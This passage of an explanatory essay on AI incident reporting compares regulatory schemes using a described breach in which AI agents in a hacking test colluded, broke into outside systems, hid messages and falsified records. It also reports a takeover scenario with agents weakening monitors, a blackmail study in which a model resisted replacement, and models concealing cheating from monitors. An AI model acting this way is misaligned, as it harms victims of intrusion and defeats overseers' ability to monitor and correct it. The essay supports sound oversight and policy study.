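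The word "uninstructed" excludes cases in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, because the agencies treat that agent as instructed. An executive at a security company objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document is written for the laboratory, not for the organisations that agents break into. Separating instructed from uninstructed behaviour helps engineers, because an agent that obeys an attacker needs a different repair from one that strays from its task unprompted, but the owner of a damaged system needs to hear about both.

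Hoefer reports that after the visa applications a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. In July two members of the House of Representatives proposed a law that would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model shut down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

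In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, published a draft of its own exchange for incident reports, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots as an example to learn from and says the aim is shared learning, not blame. Members would report some near misses, as well as cases where an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects something is wrong.

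*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their fixes within 90 days. Members would also have to tell customers within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SAFE's staff would look for failures that recur across companies. Members would get no legal protection for reporting.

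An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an AI agent is its flight recorder and that experts should be able to examine it after an accident. NASA's aviation reporting system relies on written accounts. SAFE would ask for more by requesting the logs of a company's own failure, and it would not give the company the protection that a pilot gets.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once filed a report with NASA, objects that SAFE's members would run it themselves, with governments only as observers. Pilots trust NASA because it is public, cannot punish them and sells nothing. He wants reports to stay confidential but lessons to be public by default, because people outside the membership also build AI systems.

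Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act comes closest to copying the NTSB. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes a five-member board that could not regulate anyone but could compel companies to hand over evidence. It would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and failures of oversight, then publish its findings. Organisations and individuals could also report near misses voluntarily, with names removed. Unlike METR and Redwood, the board would not need a company's invitation to investigate. But the bill covers cybersecurity, so the board probably could not investigate a chatbot's effect on a suicidal teenager.

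### The Hugging Face breach under each scheme

OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in on 20 July 2026, so the table counts deadlines from that day.

| Scheme | Does the breach count? | Deadline | Who investigates | Protection for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Probably | 25 July | The developer | Staff, under EU whistleblower law |
| California's SB 53 | No, state officials say | 4 August, if it had counted | The developer, with a state review | Mainly staff who handle these risks |
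| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not | 23 July, if it had applied and counted | The developer | Staff, under general state law |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes | None | The developer, perhaps with auditors | None |
| SAFE (proposed) | Yes | 24 July to SAFE, 19 August to the public, 18 October for repairs | The developer, with analysis by SAFE | Confidentiality, but no legal protection |
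| Markey's board (proposed) | Possibly, if it is "major" | None for near misses | The board | Names removed from near-miss reports |

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The brief notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely with one another. OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, well within SAFE's 30-day limit, but took 37 days to publish its full account.

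California's answer drew the most criticism. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied.

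That clause seems to have had too little scrutiny. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR and Redwood's report revealed that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The exemption covers only tests designed to draw out deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill. The state could still argue that the falsifications were meant to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff, and were too small to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, the developer makes the initial judgement in its own case.

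Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, rather than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm. That wording fits the breach better, though lawyers could still have argued about whether the risk had demonstrably risen. OpenAI has since asked for a tougher SB 53, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

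The three earlier sightings inside OpenAI matter more than the deadline for reporting the attack. Under the NIST definition, an incident does not need an outside victim, so the agents that took over an internal service in early July had already caused a control incident. The unauthorised messages that a team noticed in late May were at least a near miss. Reporting them then would have given an outside body about six weeks' notice. That might not have helped, because OpenAI's staff let the test continue after hearing the alarm on 27 June. But someone who had seen similar reports from another developer would have had a better reason to stop the test.

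A reporting deadline also does nothing about the time before discovery. The total delay is

delay = time to notice + time to report,

and the law limits only the second part. An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to Philadelphia's police on 18 July. TechRadar's article says that it went unnoticed for 72 days, and Hoefer says that the company told the police in early October. At most about two of the twelve weeks came after the discovery. Regulators could shorten the first part by requiring developers to search their transcripts regularly, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

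### Seven changes, and too many reports

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. Most of them answer something that went wrong in the Hugging Face case.

| GovAI's recommendation | The matching problem |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The late May sighting stayed inside OpenAI |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The attack came from a test, not a product |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided whether to let investigators in and agreed their questions |
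| Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent acted | Hugging Face did not know which model had broken in |
| Specify the data that developers must keep | OpenAI could not recover the time of each action |
| Test "safe harbour" protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI's first announcement left out the earlier sightings |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | Staff closed one hole after the July outage, and agents were soon online again |

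Including near misses from training could produce more reports than anyone can read. In its own review, Anthropic found one break-in per 47,000 test runs. At that rate, a developer making ten million runs a month would have more than 200 break-ins a month, and near misses would be far more common. NASA's analysts already struggle to study every pilot report in depth.

Regulators could ask for a full account of each serious event, a monthly count of the rest, and the number of runs. From these figures they could calculate a failure rate, which news-based incident databases cannot provide. Developers would need to use the same definition of a near miss, or the most careful company would again look the most dangerous.

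### When a report becomes evidence

Candid reports create a legal risk for companies. Hoefer says a useful report states what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguard fell short. Plaintiffs and prosecutors want the same information. California's attorney general is already investigating the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over its chatbot.

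Lawyers' advice shows how this could change what companies write. The National Law Review article notes that the NIST document does not mention legal privilege, the rule that keeps advice between lawyers and clients out of court. To keep that protection, the article suggests that companies have lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate. This is sensible for a company, but other developers are unlikely to learn much from an investigation designed to stay confidential.

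US law bars people suing for damages from using the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's analysis of its own mistakes while leaving logs and dates available to people it has harmed. The company could lose that protection if it reported late or left out something it knew.

A commenter on Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. He also argued that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft do without anyone's report, while the public learns about AI incidents only when a developer chooses to disclose them. His second point is a little too strong, since Hugging Face noticed its intruder itself and, in another case he gives, a firewall, not the developer, caught an agent that Alibaba was training. The Potomac collision also showed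 that radar records are of little use if nobody studies them. But most test runs leave no trace outside the developer's own computers, so a voluntary scheme depends heavily on companies' willingness to report incidents.

Protection for individuals may be easier to defend than protection for companies. A pilot who reports to NASA is usually admitting a personal slip, and the airline gets no immunity. An equivalent AI scheme would let an engineer report an ignored alarm to a neutral body that removes names. Of the schemes above, Markey's bill comes closest. But anonymity would be hard to keep because only a few people at a few companies would know about any one alarm.

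### Is a smaller failure a warning?

These schemes assume that small failures can give useful warning of large ones. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, argues that the breach was such a warning. Writing for herself and not for METR, she judged that it was more than halfway from the test-cheating documented six months earlier to a full takeover by AI systems. She was surprised by, among other things, the number of agents, their willingness to sacrifice their own results for the group and their research into altering their own transcripts.

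In the scenario she describes, agents first set up a hidden operation on an AI developer's own computers. They then weaken the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer, more capable models. Meanwhile the developer hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents effectively control what it builds next. She thinks agents could soon be capable of the first step, perhaps within six months.

Her account deserves weight because she read the transcripts and changed her mind as a result. The word "halfway" is harder to assess, because nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover and she compares only two points in time. A more modest interpretation is that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test and found that secrecy and teamwork helped. If so, removing impossible tasks might prevent much of the behaviour. Giving the same model solvable tasks could distinguish the two interpretations,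 but no such experiment has appeared in public.

Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and she thinks they easily could have. That worry connects her view to an older and darker one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, that people must get the control of very powerful AI right on the "first critical try". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

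1. While AI systems are too weak to overpower people, their failures are survivable and people can learn from them.
2. Once a system is strong enough, a failure of control may kill everyone, so nobody can learn from it.
3. Engineers must therefore develop their methods on weak systems and rely on them for strong ones, under conditions they have never tested.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a related problem in 2014, which he called the treacherous turn. A system with harmful goals that knew it was weak would behave well until it no longer had to. Its clean record would then be no evidence of safety. In terms of probability,

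odds of "waiting" after a clean record = odds before × P(clean record if waiting) ÷ P(clean record if safe).

A perfectly patient system is certain to have a clean record, just as a safe one is. The fraction therefore equals 1, so a clean record of any length leaves the odds unchanged. The rule applied earlier to Concorde fails here too, because it assumes that every flight carries the same risk.

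How much a clean test record proves depends on whether real systems would be that patient. Suppose that a system with bad intentions gave itself away in 1 per cent of tests. Its chance of a clean record over 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so such a record would be strong evidence against bad intentions. The agents in the Hugging Face case gave themselves away constantly on a message board with more than 70,000 entries, so models of this kind evidently do produce warnings. The rate at which models give themselves away could fall as they get better at recognising when someone is watching, and developers could not easily tell that from improving behaviour.

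In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but denied that people can learn nothing important from experiments and failures before it. How much those lessons help depends on whether strong systems fail in ways that weaker ones already show, or whether some new ability changes the kind of failure. Cotra's stages somewhat support Christiano's view, because they would take months and give people several chances to notice the problem. But they also include weakening the monitors, which would remove some of those chances.

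René Amalberti argues that minor events stop predicting disasters in very safe systems, those with fewer than about one accident per 100,000 uses. One break-in per 47,000 test runs is more frequent than that, though the two kinds of event are only roughly comparable. His argument therefore applies less to AI agents, which are not yet that safe, so their common faults are still informative.

### Do lessons outlast the model?

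Lessons from AI incidents can go out of date sooner than lessons from plane crashes, because aircraft designs are stable while AI developers replace models within months, and each new model can behave differently. California's yearly summary may therefore describe failures of models that developers have already retired. The categories used to classify incidents also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago.

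The NIST practices suggest that, before restarting, a developer should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded actions. The developer could also use these records to test later models. It could put each new model in the situation that led to the breach, with impossible tasks and a shared system that agents could misuse, and record what the model does.

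ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes, in its account of a government workshop, that AI systems can respond differently to the same situation. One replay therefore proves little. If a failure happens once in 47,000 runs, a developer would need about 141,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and a thousand runs would catch it about 2 per cent of the time. Recreating the right conditions avoids most of those runs. In the breach, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, so a faithful reconstruction might show the behaviour within a few attempts.

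Fixing a model can also hide evidence of the problem. If a developer trains a model not to do what its monitors detected, the model may learn to avoid detection instead, which an aircraft cannot do. OpenAI researchers saw something like this in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The NIST document therefore recommends recovery methods that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to see.

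NIST plans more guidance on logs, evidence and information-sharing, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If developers stored incidents in a common format that let other companies rerun them, companies could at least use one model's failures to test other models.

### Provoking failures on purpose

AI developers can make their systems fail on purpose, as Farnborough's engineers did with the Comet cabin in the tank, but on a much larger scale. They can create a situation that might lead a model to misbehave and run it thousands of times, changing one detail at a time.

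In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave leading models control of an invented company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. No real person was at risk, and the researchers could see how the behaviour changed when they removed the threat or the conflict. They noted that they had built the scenario to leave few other options, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often models would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

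The same study exposed a weakness in such tests. When the researchers asked the model to consider whether it was being tested, it attempted blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and about 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. But if models behave better when they suspect a test, a good result may reflect that suspicion rather than how they would behave in a real situation.

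A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. According to TechRadar, Anthropic had told its models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. The models then attacked real systems. SAFE's draft rules would still require a report in such a case. A test meant to reveal failures safely can therefore cause real harm, unless the people running it check its boundaries as carefully as Farnborough's engineers sealed the tank.

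Tests also depend on somebody imagining the failure beforehand. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks of advanced AI depend on context and may appear only after release, which limits what testing can prevent. They recommend a system for reporting adverse events, like those in health care and transport. The breach supports their argument. ExploitGym's designers were testing whether one agent could exploit a flaw, and nobody set out to test what over a thousand agents would do after finding a way to talk to each other. Harm that builds up across many users, such as biased scores or lost jobs, will not show up in a laboratory at all.

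Developers cannot test a whole takeover or mass-casualty attack, so they test the steps, and it is easy to misjudge the overall risk when combining the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires four failures and that tests put the chance of each at 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, the chance of all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If a single trait, such as a willingness to deceive, causes all four, the chance could be close to one in ten. Testing the steps separately cannot show which case applies. Regulators face the same problem when they accept a calculated failure rate for an aircraft system, and experience with the system in service has often corrected the estimate. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to service experience is an incident such as the breach, in which one group of agents evaded network limits, sent secret messages and falsified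 records within a few days.
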